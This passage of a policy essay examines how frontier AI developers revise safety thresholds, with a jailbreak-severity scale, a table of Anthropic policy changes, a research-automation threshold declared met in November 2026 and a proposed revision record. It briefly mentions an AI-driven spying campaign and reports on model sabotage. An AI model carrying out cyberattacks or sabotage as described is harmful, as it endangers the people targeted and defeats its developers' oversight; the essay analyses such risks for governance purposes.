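The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can move the rating. The zero point for capability gain rises as tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores 2 today could score 0 in 2028 if a free model can do the same things by then. The Forum stresses that a flaw scored zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary security practice should deal with it.

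This is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one that offers attackers nothing new prevents little harm, but it would track poorly whether models are getting safer. Suppose researchers report 40 jailbreaks in 2026 and another 40 in 2028, and the number with a capability gain above zero falls from 20 to 8. Either the safeguards or the free alternatives may have improved. If raters score the 2028 jailbreaks against 2026 tools and find 30 above zero, better alternatives are the more likely explanation. The Forum could make such comparisons possible by attaching a dated list of reference tools to every rating.

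The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then. In July, Anthropic, one of the Forum's founding members, proposed a similar scale with a moving baseline.

### Learning or retreat

Anthropic keeps a dated public list of changes to its policy, which makes it the easiest company to study. The table leaves out the changes to testing intervals and to the measurement of AI progress, which earlier sections covered.

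| Date | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt without human help leads to further tests instead of stronger safeguards | Looser | The level first chosen did not warrant stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two for AI research instead of one | More detailed | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
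| May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state | Looser | The threats in question depend little on employees stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Promises to delay depend on competitors | Looser | One company cannot control the overall risk |
| April 2026 | The Trust can request outside review of risk reports | Tighter | None in the list |
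| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons covers damage comparable to COVID-19, where it had required far more, but the model must be able to replace a rare expert | Mixed | To match the threat more closely |

The revision can be read as learning, since Anthropic wrote its first thresholds with little experience and said it would revise them. In the first of his two posts on version 3, thezvi grants that the old policy led to stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and that legislators later wrote the idea into law. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for version 3.0 within Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals.

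On the other reading, Anthropic relaxed its rules once following them meant giving something up. thezvi argues that people made important decisions relying on the old promises, and that breaking them makes later agreements between companies and governments harder. He also objects that Anthropic now only has to make a "strong argument" for safety and judges for itself whether the argument is strong.

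Some revisions fit both readings. In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed its testing deadline and dropped the sixfold buffer. It disclosed at the same time that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. Anthropic says the extra three days led to better tests. A critic can reply that the company missed two of its own requirements and then removed them. Anthropic disclosed these failures voluntarily, which counts in its favour.

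The change to the research thresholds is harder to defend. Two weeks after Anthropic published the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research and kept only a much higher one. The sabotage reports continued in another form, because the new policy has a separate category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. But no threshold remained between the models of the time and a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

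Cyberattacks are a similar case. Version 2.2 described a dangerous level of cyber ability but set no formal threshold for it, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Jackson and colleagues recount that in November 2025 Anthropic's investigators had described a spying campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. OpenAI has since placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic says classifiers block dangerous cyber requests to its Claude Fable 5 model, but without a threshold, outsiders can't tell what level of ability would oblige the company to do more.

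The stated reason for a revision is the best guide to which reading fits. Anthropic decided that a level of autonomy was less dangerous than it had thought, a claim that later evidence could support or refute. The main reason for version 3.0 concerned what competitors might do. That may be a good reason to promise less, but it isn't evidence that the old threshold was in the wrong place.

### A threshold met in November 2026

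On 2 November 2026, in documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet the rewritten research threshold. Three days later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

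METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes.

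On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is some evidence that a company can still show restraint after weakening its written promises. But version 3.4 of its policy doesn't make a pause automatic when a model crosses the threshold, so nobody could have predicted the pause from the policy alone.

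Anthropic last revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date METR's finding applies to. The new wording made the threshold harder to cross in some circumstances, and Anthropic's list of changes doesn't show whether the July models would have crossed the April version.

### A record of each revision

A developer can let outsiders check a revision by publishing six things: the old line, the new line, the reason, the evidence, who approved the change, and what both lines say about past models. Here is such a record for the July change, as far as public documents allow:

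| Entry | July 2026 change to the research threshold |
|---|---|
| Old line | Progress at twice the rate expected without significant AI help |
| New line | Progress at twice that rate and also twice the fastest extended rate seen without such help |
| Reason | AI that merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere should not count as a crossing |
| Evidence | An argument, with no measurements |
| Approval | The board, after consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, as the policy requires |
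| Past verdicts under both lines | Not in the list of changes |

To fill in the last row, the developer applies both lines to the same data. Suppose it would expect 12 points of progress a year without AI help, and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help is 16. The old line is then 24 points a year and the new one 32. Suppose also that AI plausibly caused the speed-up in each of these periods:

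| Measured progress | Old line (24) | New line (32) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points a year | Below | Below |
| 27 points a year | Crossed | Below |
| 30 points a year | Crossed | Below |
| 35 points a year | Crossed | Crossed |

The revision removes two crossings and adds none. The revision may still be right, but the developer has to explain why progress of 27 or 30 points a year was less worrying than it had thought. If the developer can't recompute an earlier result because it no longer has the model or the test, it should record that too.

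Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already preserves the original wording of the company's former safety goals, with the date the company set each one, its target date and its outcome. A threshold record would also include the evidence and the recomputed verdicts.

A record of revisions works only if the original threshold was specific. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI's requirement for safeguards at the High level to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is very vague. A company can change what it accepts as sufficient without changing the text, and a list of revisions would not show this. The developer should also record how it applied the threshold to each model, including the score and the safeguards it accepted. After changing the threshold, it should apply both the old and new versions to at least the next model.
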